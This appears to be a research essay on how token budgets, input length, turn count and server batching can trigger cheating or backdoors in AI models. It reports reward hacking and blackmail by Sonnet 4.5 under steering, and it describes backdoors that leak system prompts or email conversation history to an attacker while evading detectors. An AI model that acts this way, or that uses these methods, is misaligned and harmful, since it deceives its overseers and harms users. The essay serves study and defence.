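In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic interpretability researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activations for each emotion. They subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, then removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. This left one direction in the model's activation space for each emotion.

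Researchers can measure how strongly a direction of this kind is active at any point in a text. They can also add it to the activations, which is called steering, and see how the output changes. The authors stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

The directions respond to the meaning of numbers. In one test, the prompts differed only in the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction became less active. A falling token count might have a similar effect, since it is also a number whose meaning depends on what the model is doing.

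Anthropic's 2026 summary of the same name includes one example of this from a real transcript. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" direction became active when the model noted how quickly it was using up its token budget. The example does not show how often this happens, or whether the model's work got worse as a result.

The steering experiments provide separate evidence. In one set, the model had to solve programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet without cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. In the addition task, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast solution that worked only for such lists. Passing a test without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. The "desperate" direction grew more active with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating and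 fell once the tests passed.

Steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking across a set of such tasks, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Steering had the same effects on blackmail in a test where the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

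The steering experiments support the claim that activating "desperate" causes cheating, but they do not test whether a low token budget causes cheating in this way. The researchers added the direction themselves and did not vary the budget, and a low budget might activate "desperate" far less strongly than they did. The programming tasks also had no honest solution, whereas a task may still have one when few tokens remain. To test whether low budgets cause cheating through "desperate", researchers would have to give the model solvable tasks with different stated budgets and measure both how strongly "desperate" is activated and how often the model cheats. They could then steer against "desperate" in the low-budget runs to see whether the cheating stopped.

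When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model cheated with visible outbursts in capital letters. When they turned "desperate" up, cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning was composed and methodical. A tester who reads transcripts for signs of pressure would miss those cases.

### Newer models

Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, though partner companies that host the model set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic's documentation says that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic token count. Newer Claude models therefore don't receive the count that Cognition's report points to unless someone adds it.

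Developers can restore the countdown by setting a task budget. Anthropic offered task budgets on Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 by June 2026, and says that the countdown helps the model set priorities and "finish gracefully". The company clearly wants behaviour to depend on the remaining budget. A tester needs to know whether the work also gets worse in ways that aren't mentioned in the model's output.

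Anthropic's advice to developers has also moved away from Cognition's workaround. In *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, a guide to the software that surrounds an agent, Martin (2026) lists "hiding or distorting resource signals" among the practices that hold back current Claude models. Cognition's workaround fairly clearly distorts a resource signal, since it enables a million-token window and stops at a fifth of it.

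Newer models still estimate context length imperfectly when no count is displayed. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models how many tokens their prompts contained. GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. A model that makes this error would overestimate the space it has left, which is the opposite of what Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5. Adding token counts to the prompt improved the estimates, especially when the counts appeared close to the question. A behaviour tied to remaining space would probably be erratic in a model that has to guess the count, and much more regular if the count is displayed.

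Better models will not necessarily fix this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to predict upper and lower bounds on the budget it still needed, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. How well an agent did the tasks correlated at only about 0.35 with how well it judged its budget. However, this measures estimation, and an agent could estimate badly without ever cutting corners.

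### How rewards could teach a model to switch

If the action that earns the highest reward depends on the budget, and the model can read the budget, reinforcement learning tends to make the model's behaviour depend on the budget too.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks with long and short token budgets. When the budget is long, the agent usually has enough tokens to finish and thorough tests catch most shortcuts, so honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 and a shortcut earns 0.1. When the budget is short, the agent often runs out of tokens before finishing, so honest work earns 0.4. The company also runs fewer tests on these episodes to save time, so a shortcut earns 0.9. Short budgets make up 30% of training.

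| Behaviour | Long budget | Short budget | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Honest when long, shortcut when short | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The averages weight the two columns by 0.7 and 0.3, so honest work earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. An agent that cannot detect the budget has to behave the same way in both cases, and it does better by being honest. Mixing the two behaviours at random would earn it between 0.34 and 0.68. An agent that reads the budget can earn 0.83 by switching. The company has therefore rewarded a model for cheating only when its budget is short, even though nobody wrote a poisoned example.

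Hiding the budget would not always keep the agent honest. If a fraction p of the episodes are short, the average reward is 0.8 − 0.4p for honest work and 0.1 + 0.8p for the shortcut. When p is above about 0.58, an agent that can't see the budget does better by cheating all the time. Constant cheating would be worse for users but much easier to notice, because the agent would also cheat in ordinary tests.

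The better remedy is to fix the grading. If the company catches a fraction c of the shortcuts on short episodes and gives them a reward of zero, a shortcut earns 0.9 × (1 − c) on average. This falls below the 0.4 for honest work once c exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. The detection rate has to exceed this threshold on the short episodes themselves, because a high average over all of training could hide a lower rate there.

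An agent might never learn the switch even when the rewards favour it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries. Early in training, before the agent has learned to treat the two budgets differently, the shortcut reduces its reward by 0.34 on average, so training makes the shortcut less likely under both budgets. If the agent stops trying the shortcut before it learns to use the budget, training can no longer reinforce the shortcut on the short episodes.

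How a company limits length also affects what the agent learns. Subtracting the same small amount from the reward for every token, in every episode, favours brevity everywhere, and perhaps shortcuts everywhere, but gives the agent no reason to behave differently under different budgets. The agent has a reason to do so if the limit varies between episodes and it can read the limit or infer it from something else in the prompt. But if short budgets always came with small bug fixes, for example, the agent could learn to cut corners on small bug fixes and ignore the budget. Using the same tasks with many different budgets would prevent this and make the budget the best predictor of when to cut corners, much as clean examples made the trigger more precise in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

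### Experimental support for the example

Researchers already train agents with token budgets that the agents can see. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. The prompt states a budget, and after each step the agent sees how many tokens it has left and how many the last step used. Before each step, it must state how many tokens it will use. Only the agent's own reasoning and code count towards the total.

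*ContextBudget* (2026) has a setup even closer to the two agents in the example. Its search agent learns when to compress its earlier work to make room for new results. One version receives the number and percentage of tokens remaining, while another uses the learned policy without any budget information. But this agent is choosing what to summarise, and neither version can earn more reward by being dishonest.

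There is also evidence that training can strengthen budget-dependent behaviour. Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to make agents stop early and raise alerts when they were unlikely to finish. Early stopping saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on attempts that failed anyway. If an agent misjudged its chances and stopped with plenty of its token budget left, the same behaviour would look like context anxiety. The two cases differ in whether the agent's estimate is right and whether it tells the user that it is stopping.

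The reward table is the least supported part of the example. Sofroniew and colleagues show that Sonnet 4.5 can find solutions that pass flawed tests, so a shortcut can certainly earn a higher reward than honest work on some tasks. But their tasks were evaluations, and they did not train a model on rewards that favoured shortcuts only under short budgets. Cognition could observe Sonnet 4.5's behaviour but not the rewards that had shaped it, and its report fits other training histories as well as it fits the example. The model might have learned the behaviour from human writing in which people rush when they run out of time, or, as GPT-OSS-20B did, from solutions that mention a lack of space.

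Experiments on misalignment are relevant to whether the bad behaviour in the example would stay confined to the context where it was learned. The fish-recipe experiments in *Conditional misalignment* and Clarke and colleagues' grading-script experiment both suggest that a context resembling the bad part of the training data can bring out behaviour that ordinary questions do not. By analogy, a model rewarded for shortcuts under small budgets might behave worse in other ways when it reads that few tokens remain. It would be worth testing such a model on general questions as well as coding tasks under a low budget.

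Both studies used supervised fine-tuning on examples the researchers chose. Reinforcement learning might confine the behaviour less neatly, since the model generates its own attempts and receives only a score. The example is therefore a plausible mechanism, with better evidence for some parts than others, and it might explain the Sonnet 4.5 case.

### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

The switching agent in the example works much like a backdoored model. It has a trigger (a short budget) and a payload (the shortcut), and it does well on ordinary tests. Faulty code does the user the same harm whether the fault was accidental or planted.

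The word "backdoor" usually implies that somebody planned the behaviour, but a model can also learn it from its training rewards, and an investigator should respond differently in each case. If someone planted it, the company needs to find out who had access to the data or weights and what else they might have changed. If it came from the rewards, the company needs to fix its grading, and blaming a data supplier would waste time.

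Planted and accidental behaviour may also differ in form. An attacker can choose a rare trigger and a damaging payload, and can train the model until the attack success rate is close to 100%. Without an attacker, nobody is training for that precision. Cognition describes a tendency that grew as the limit approached and that stronger reminders could largely override. It also involved a signal that Anthropic documents publicly. Such a pattern is easier to look for than a secret phrase, because a tester can list the documented signals and vary them one at a time. But it may be harder to recognise in a single transcript, since slightly rushed work looks much like ordinary mediocre work.

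For these reasons, it is clearer to keep "backdoor" for behaviour that someone planted and to call the Sonnet 4.5 case budget-dependent behaviour. "Trigger" works for both because it refers only to the condition. Testers will often find the condition before they learn the origin, if they learn it at all, because the weights contain no record of anyone's intentions.

Some cases will fall between a planted backdoor and behaviour learned by accident. An attacker with access to the training environment could weaken the tests on short-budget episodes, so that reinforcement learning teaches the model to take shortcuts when its budget is small. The training data would contain no poisoned examples, and the resulting model might be identical to one whose developers had been careless with the same tests. Only the history of the grading code would distinguish the two cases. An outsider who never touched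 the training could also exploit an accidental switch by setting a small budget on a task where shortcuts do harm.

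## Input length and conversation depth as triggers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could track its remaining context because the server wrote a token count into the prompt. A model can also respond to the length of its input without being told it, because length affects the model's internal calculations. In May 2026, Wen and colleagues used this to build backdoors that activate on long inputs but not short ones, whatever the text is about.

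### How length reaches the model

Most open language models encode position with a method called rotary positional embedding, or RoPE. Attention compares a vector for the current token, the query, with the key of each earlier token. RoPE first rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their positions. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the resulting score is

qᵀ R(n − m) k,

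where R(n − m) is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. An input of 100 tokens contains a pair that is 99 positions apart, while an input of 50 tokens contains no pair more than 49 apart. Attention therefore carries information about length even if the text contains no count.

Dropping the positional encoding would not remove this information. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no positional encoding. They also trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict each token's position. The probes did no better than chance on the first layer, but by the middle layers they did about as well as on a model with an ordinary learned encoding. Haviv and colleagues suspect that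 the information comes from one-way attention, because later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to. Models that attend in both directions lack this clue, and they trained very badly without an encoding.

Ordinary models also track how much they have written. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had open models summarise sentences and used the models' activations to predict how many tokens they had generated so far. In Llama-2-7B, the output of the second attention layer accounted for at least 95% of the variation in that number. Scaling a few of the units most closely tied to length changed the summaries' length, so the models were using this information.

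### Threshold, band and exact triggers

Wen and colleagues define the length L(x) as the number of tokens in the whole formatted input, excluding padding that the model ignores. A threshold trigger holds when L(x) ≥ τ, for a chosen length τ. A band trigger holds when τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂, and an exact trigger holds only when L(x) = τ. A threshold suits an attacker who wants ordinary use to set off the payload. An exact trigger makes sense only for someone who can write the input and count its tokens.

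The basic experiment used AG News, a collection of news items in four categories. The team added 300 items of the trigger length, all labelled "World", to 3,000 correctly labelled items. They fine-tuned four open models on the mixture: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B. The poisoned items read naturally at their length, because the models could otherwise have learned to respond to filler or abrupt endings instead of length.

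Attack success rates were above 96% for every model and every kind of trigger. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini reached 100% with every trigger. Gemma's rate was slightly lower with the exact trigger (96.88%) than with the threshold (99.49%), and the exact trigger lowered its accuracy on clean inputs by less than a point. The attack worked equally well on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, though clean accuracy on MMLU fell by about 5.6 points. Model size made little difference within the Gemma family, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

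A clean model already labels about a quarter of AG News items "World", so the baseline attack success rate is about 25%. Some of the tests may have used as few as 32 items, since Gemma's 96.88% is what 31 hits out of 32 would give, and the clean model's 25.00% would be 8 out of 32.

The attack can work with fewer than 300 poisoned examples. With 90, the average rate was 91.43% (±8.49 points), and it levelled off near 100% once poisoned examples made up about 5% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of backdoors triggered by words depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor but 100 were not, even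 though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

This result probably does not carry over to length. Clean text almost never contains a secret phrase, so adding more of it does little to teach a model to ignore the phrase. But any large collection of clean text contains long inputs, and each one with a normal answer is evidence against a length backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested this effect by adding correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition.

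| Trigger | 20 conflicting examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 96.88% | 96.68% | 78.12% |
| Band | 98.10% | 96.20% | 86.71% |
| Threshold | 97.96% | 96.43% | 94.90% |

The threshold trigger held up best, presumably because poisoned examples across a wide range of lengths reinforce one another. Still, 100 clean examples is a small number. If this test also used 300 poisoned examples, three quarters of the training examples at the trigger length were still poisoned. In a real dataset, ordinary long examples could far outnumber poisoned ones. An auditor should look hardest at lengths that the clean data rarely reaches, because few examples there would counteract a backdoor.

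In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with hidden traits, clean data had the opposite effect and made the backdoor more precise. Their clean examples did not contain the trigger, whereas the clean examples here contain it and have correct labels that contradict the payload.

### A blurred boundary

A backdoored model's behavior changes gradually around a learned threshold. In one version of the attack, the model was trained to reveal the operator's system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It already did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, but did not do so every time until the input reached 67 tokens. With realistic prompts, whenever the model began to leak the prompt, it copied it correctly. None of the test prompts had appeared in training, so the model had learned to copy whatever prompt was in its context.

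Wen and colleagues attribute the blur to positional encoding, since RoPE changes only slightly from one position to the next. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, breaks lines in fixed-width text, and its findings are consistent with this explanation. In one pair of examples, the current line had room for "tin" but not for "aluminum", and the model wrote "tin" but started a new line before "aluminum". The model isn't given the width or a character count. It infers the width from the earlier lines and works out its place in the current line by adding up the lengths of the tokens.

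The model represents character counts from 1 to 150 along a smooth curve in a six-dimensional space, with neighbouring counts close together. Probes on the early layers typically missed the true count by about five characters, and the features for position in the line responded to wider ranges as the count increased. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for one count with those for another, they changed whether the model broke the line.

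This count restarts on every line, so it differs from input length. But if models represent token counts in a similar way, they would have trouble telling nearby lengths apart, and a threshold in the thousands could be less precise than one at 64. The line-breaking also shows that a production model can learn from ordinary text, with no attacker involved, to change its output as it approaches an unstated limit.

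Training on normal examples just below the length threshold makes the boundary sharper. In the AG News experiments, these examples made the backdoor less likely to activate below the threshold, but also lowered its highest success rate. Wen and colleagues used similar examples to combine length with a trigger word, so that the payload appeared reliably only when both conditions were met. A tester who varied only the length of ordinary text would miss this kind of backdoor.

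### Which aspect of length matters

A long input takes up more slots in memory than a short one, its last tokens have higher position numbers, and its first and last tokens are further apart. To separate these differences, the team changed the position numbers given to a Gemma-3-4B model with a 90-token threshold, without changing the text.

The inputs were news items of 30 to 60 tokens, well short of the threshold. The researchers first added 40 or 80 to every position number. The model answered "World" 24.2% of the time, the same rate as with normal numbering and about as often as the label occurs naturally. They then multiplied the position numbers, which spreads the tokens out. The model answered "World" 81.7% of the time with double spacing and every time with triple spacing.

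The RoPE formula explains both results. Adding c to every position leaves distances unchanged, because (n + c) − (m + c) = n − m. Multiplying every position by s stretches the distances, so the two ends of a T-token input are s(T − 1) positions apart. For a normal input at the 90-token threshold, that distance is 89. Triple spacing gives even a 30-token input a distance of 87, so every input in the test would pass the threshold or come very close to it. Double spacing reaches the threshold only for inputs of 46 tokens or more. If the lengths were spread evenly between 30 and 60, about half the inputs would pass. Including the "World" answers that the rest would get anyway, the expected rate is about 61%. The actual rate was higher, perhaps because many inputs were near 60 tokens or because the boundary is blurred.

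Stretching also puts neighbouring words two or three positions apart, an arrangement that did not occur in training. That alone might bias the model towards one answer. Running a clean model on the same stretched inputs would show whether it does.

The stretched inputs had no more tokens than the originals, so the number of earlier tokens available to attention cannot explain why the backdoor fired. The backdoor appears to depend on the positional encoding, although Haviv and colleagues showed that models can learn position without one.

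In another test, the team placed 50 dummy tokens before or after a 50-token item and masked them from attention. The rate of "World" answers was 26.7% with or without the padding, but 100% for a real 100-token item. Servers often pad short requests to match longer ones in the same batch, and correctly masked padding should not set off this kind of trigger.

The researchers also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random long input above a random short one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes easily recovered length from the early layers of both the clean and the backdoored model. In the clean model, the score fell to 0.90 by layer 34, as the later layers determined the article's topic. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 through the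 last layer.

The backdoor's effect on the model's answers explains part of that difference. Late activations largely reflect the answer a model is about to give, and this model answers "World" to all the long inputs but to only about a quarter of the short ones. The answer alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.88. The rest of the gap suggests that the backdoored model also keeps information about length itself through to the end. But 0.90 is also a high score, so finding length in the late layers of an unfamiliar model does not show that it has a backdoor.

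### Conversations that grow past the threshold

In a chatbot or an agent, L(x) covers the whole conversation, because the application resends it on every turn. A user can therefore cross the threshold just by continuing to talk. Wen and colleagues simulated this with a backdoored model that had an email tool. The payload was a tool call that would send the conversation history to the attacker.

| Conversation length | Trials | Produced the tool call | Included the correct history |
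|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The trend is clear, but the rate in the last row comes from 25 tool calls in 32 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 89%. The researchers counted the history as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the real conversation, so the figures do not show how often the model copied all of it. They also did not assume that an application would carry out the call, and some applications ask the user first. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

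A length trigger depends on the context the model receives, which may differ greatly in length from the conversation the user remembers. A long system prompt brings the input closer to the threshold before the user types anything, so the same model could misbehave in one product and not in another. An application that drops old messages might keep the input below the threshold indefinitely. One that replaces the history with a summary could deactivate the backdoor until the input grew past the threshold again.

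Further training only partly removed the behaviour. The team fine-tuned a model with the system-prompt backdoor, which they had planted using coding data, on AG News, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as for a model that had never had the backdoor, so the score would give the owner no reason to suspect anything. Among existing defences, ONION and BAIT missed the length trigger, and STRIP caught it only under some conditions.

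### Counting turns

The conversation experiment cannot distinguish the effect of length from that of depth, because the number of turns rose with the number of tokens. Earlier that year, *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) described a backdoor that depends on the turn number. A model can learn to count turns from the markers that separate speakers, regardless of message length. Rewording a message does not change its turn number, so filters that clean up the user's text do not remove the trigger.

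In the January version of the work, the backdoor activated on every even-numbered turn and made the model output a fixed, harmless sentence announcing it. Lu and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Qwen3, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They counted a conversation as a success only if this payload appeared on every even turn. They report an average attack success rate of 99.52% across the four models, and 99.19% on conversations from other datasets. In the main test, the payload never appeared on an odd turn.

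A length threshold could not produce this pattern, because a conversation gets longer with every turn. But the pattern does not quite prove that the models were counting. Each model could see its earlier replies, so it could have followed a much simpler rule: produce the payload if the previous reply was normal, and otherwise answer normally. With no previous reply on the first turn, it would answer normally and then alternate. The team also tried payloads on every third or fourth turn, which would require looking back a little further but not counting from the beginning.

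A later revision of the paper has a more convincing design. Its main backdoor stays inactive until the ninth turn, so the history contains no earlier payload that the model could use as a cue. The average attack success rate was 98.10% on the target turns, and the rate of clean behaviour was 99.96% on other turns. A tester would still need to separate turn number from token count, since the two normally rise together. For example, eight long exchanges can contain far more tokens than nine short ones, but a backdoor that counts turns should fire only in the nine-turn conversation.

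The backdoored models in the revision kept 97.78% of the clean models' performance on average, but an individual model can lose more. In the January version, Qwen3's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell by 1.3 points, while DeepSeek's rose slightly. An owner could notice a drop of that size only by comparing the model with a clean copy.

The way the attacker inserts the backdoor also changed between versions. In the January experiments, the training data included poisoned conversations. In the revision, the attacker tampers with third-party training code that a company uses, in the part that scores the model's answers during fine-tuning. The stored conversations stay clean, so an auditor would need to check the code or test the finished model to find the backdoor. The tests would also need to run for enough turns, because a backdoor that starts at the ninth turn would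 not appear in benchmarks that ask one question at a time.

A model can count turns because the application resends the conversation, but it has no comparable record across separate requests. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to activate only after its trigger had appeared a set number of times across many sessions, giving 10,000 as an example. They had to add a component to the model to keep a running total. Once active, the backdoor succeeded about 99% of the time on text-classification tasks. An inspector could look for this component in the model's architecture, whereas a turn-count backdoor needs only the ordinary weights.

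### Length used and length allowed

The length and turn-count experiments both used models that were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues found that larger models were no less vulnerable within the range they tested, and Souly and colleagues found the same up to 13 billion parameters, so models beyond that size may well be vulnerable too. The thresholds were also short, at 64 or 90 tokens in most of the tests and several hundred in the conversation experiment, while coding agents can work with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Clean training examples of that length may be scarce, which would make a backdoor easier to plant, but a model might also represent such lengths less precisely.

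In all of these experiments except the line-breaking work, any length-dependent misbehaviour was planted by the researchers. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to act on length without an attacker, but its training text required correct line breaks, so this is weak evidence that harmful behaviour would arise in the same way.

A length trigger responds to how much context has been used, not how much remains. A 150,000-token input fills three quarters of a 200,000-token window but less than a sixth of a million-token one, and the distances between its tokens are the same in both. A pure length trigger would therefore not explain why Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking shortcuts when Cognition enabled a larger window.

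The server enforces an output limit without changing the model's input, so the limit itself cannot trigger a length backdoor. The backdoor might activate partway through a long reply, because the model's own tokens add to the total, but it would activate at the same point whether the limit was 5,000 tokens or 50,000. A low limit could prevent the payload by ending the reply before the total reached the threshold.

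## Batch size and server load as triggers

A batch-size trigger depends on how many other people are using the server at the same moment, whereas a length trigger depends on the user's own conversation. In most language models, the requests in a batch share only the weights, so a larger batch can change a result only through rounding. In some designs, however, requests compete for parts of the model. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes a backdoor in vision models that exploits this competition.

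### Expert capacity and token dropping

Many large models use mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the model can have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

Routers rarely spread tokens evenly, and hardware runs most efficiently when every expert gets the same amount of work. Some designs therefore cap the number of tokens an expert accepts in one pass. With N tokens in the batch, E experts and k experts per token, the cap is

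C = c × kN / E,

where c is called the capacity factor. An even spread would give each expert kN/E tokens, so c = 1 leaves no slack. When an expert is full, further tokens usually skip it and continue to the next layer without its contribution.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token is routed to one of them, and the batch contains eight tokens. With a capacity factor of 1, each expert has two places. If five tokens are routed to the same expert, it processes two and skips three, even though other experts have room. The expert would have processed any of those three if it had been the only token routed there, so whether a token is processed can depend on the other tokens in its batch.

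Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that the other prompts in a batch can change a model's answer. They used Mixtral-8×7B, an open model that has no cap by default, and added a cap of 38 places per expert for a batch of 96 tokens. The last of the eight prompts asked for 1 + 1. The researchers altered the other seven at random, keeping changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the other prompts filled one expert, a token from the arithmetic prompt lost its place, and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

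This answer was easy to overturn because the model had given "2" a probability of only 25.9%. The attack failed when the arithmetic prompt came first in the batch, because the router assigned places in order. It also failed when each expert had room for at least half the tokens. Still, one user's text affected which parts of the network processed another user's text, even though nobody had planted a backdoor in the model.

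### The *Capacity Overflow* backdoor

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a trained image classifier on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker controls the weights, the router and the recommended inference code, but cannot reach the victim's data or machines afterwards. The victim runs the model with that code and uses small batches when checking it for backdoors.

The backdoor produces its payload only when the batch is large and the image contains a visible trigger, a bright 16 × 16 patch in the corner of a 224 × 224 picture. Wen and colleagues tested a similar combination of length and a trigger word.

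An early layer of the model pushes any picture with the patch towards the attacker's chosen class, and a later layer cancels this effect. The cancellation works only if the later layer's experts process most of the tokens, as they do in small batches. In large batches, the supplied code lowers that layer's capacity factor and assigns places in a different order, so that the experts don't process the most informative tokens. The cancellation then fails, and the patch determines the label.

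The team tested two vision models, V-MoE and Swin-MoE, each with eight experts per mixture layer. The pictures came from 100 ImageNet classes and a set of German traffic signs.

| Model | Pictures | Attack success rate, batches up to 32 | Attack success rate, batches of 128 | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | ImageNet | 8.9% | 87.0% | 1.3 points |
| V-MoE | Traffic signs | 8.4% | 81.6% | 0.7 points |
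| Swin-MoE | ImageNet | 3.1% | 83.6% | 1.0 points |
| Swin-MoE | Traffic signs | 8.5% | 76.1% | 0.6 points |

The large contrast comes from the capacity setting, not from batch size itself. Capacity grows in proportion to the batch, so at the same capacity factor a batch of 128 is no more crowded on average than a batch of 32. In another experiment, the team kept the batch at 64 and set the capacity factor and token order by hand. The ImageNet success rates were the same as in the table, at 8.9% and 87.0% for V-MoE and 3.1% and 83.6% for Swin-MoE. At the usual capacity factor of 1.05, the success rates stayed below 5%.

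Batch size matters only because of a rule in the attacker's code. Running the same weights in other software with a fixed, ample capacity should prevent the payload at any load, while fixing the capacity factor at 0.3 should trigger it even in small tests.

A reviewer could find the rule by reading the code, although part of it would look innocent. Zou and colleagues point out that V-MoE's own designers proposed lowering the capacity factor to save computation, and reported little loss of quality when the model processed only 15% to 30% of the image patches. The change in token order is harder to justify because it discards the most useful tokens first. The attack also needs the order to change with batch size. When the attacker's order was used at a capacity factor of 0.8, the setting for small batches, the attack's success rate against Swin-MoE on ImageNet was 34.3% instead of 3.1%.

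The team ran four established backdoor detectors on all four models and two more on one of them. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small patch that makes the model assign every picture to one class, while STRIP blends pictures together and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. None of the detectors identified the backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged both traffic-sign models, but for the wrong class. The team counts these as false alarms, though a cautious buyer might still have rejected the models.

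All of these tests ran with the backdoor switched off, in batches of 32. They used a capacity factor of 1.05, which suppresses the backdoor even more than the 0.8 used for the table's small-batch figures. The same detectors might have caught the backdoor at low capacity, but the team did not test this. It recommends that auditors repeat their checks across batch sizes and capacity settings.

### Whether language-model servers drop tokens

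Zou and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their attack would carry over most directly to servers that drop tokens, but published evidence suggests that most language-model servers do not drop them.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens in training or in use, and that its operators instead copy the busiest experts onto several GPUs. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a similar approach in SGLang, an open-source server. SGLang divides a popular expert's tokens among its copies without changing the router's choices. The copies have identical weights, so a token gets the same expert whichever copy processes it. The example in AWS's *Deep dive*, a guide to serving such models on Amazon's chips, turns off the cap on tokens per expert, and NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package* documentation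 lists no dropping as the default.

Some developers have also removed the rounding differences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that keep each token's output bit-for-bit identical wherever the token sits in the batch. In such a system, a batch-triggered backdoor contained only in the weights would have no rounding differences to respond to.

Developers can still turn on token dropping in NVIDIA's library by setting a capacity factor, and MaxText's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration* guide describes the same option. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the busiest expert in OLMoE could receive more than seven times the average load while the others waited. Dropping the excess tokens made the expert layers 30% faster and reduced performance by 0.9%. A company that adopted this method for speed would recreate one of the conditions for the attack.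 Providers of closed services rarely disclose how they route tokens, so outsiders cannot rule out token dropping in those services.

In a language model, prompt length would also affect whether a cap drops tokens, because N is the number of tokens rather than users. The server processes a prompt's tokens together when it first reads them, so one long prompt can overfill an expert by itself. A tester who sends requests one at a time might therefore still see dropped tokens.

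Newer research methods make requests depend on one another without any cap on individual experts. They try to reduce the number of experts the server loads for each batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token its first few choices of expert and lets it use others only if the server is already loading them for another request.

Under this method, a model answers less accurately when it processes a request alone than when it processes it in a batch. The researchers guaranteed each token in Qwen3-30B three experts instead of the usual eight. In batches of 16, the model scored 80.0% on a mathematics contest, compared with 80.4% for the unmodified model. With only the three guaranteed experts, which is all a lone request would get, it scored 51.2%. Someone comparing single requests with normal traffic could mistake this loss of quality for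 a backdoor.

*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) instead loads a fixed number of experts for the whole batch, choosing those whose removal would change the combined results most. In Qwen3-30B, each token uses eight experts, so a budget of 12 fully covers a lone request. If 16 tokens were routed at random, they would use about 82 different experts, and the server would leave out about 70 of them. Batch size therefore affects the computation directly, without a rule like the one in *Capacity Overflow*. As the server gets busier, it might leave out an expert that had been cancelling a backdoor, but neither team tested for this.

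### A backdoor that moves data between users

Küchler and colleagues also built a backdoor that uses batching to harm other users, but it is triggered by text in the prompt rather than by batch size. The attacker types a short pattern at the start of a prompt, and the altered architecture then copies data between places in the batch. If the attacker's request runs alone, the trigger still fires, but the batch contains no other user's data to steal.

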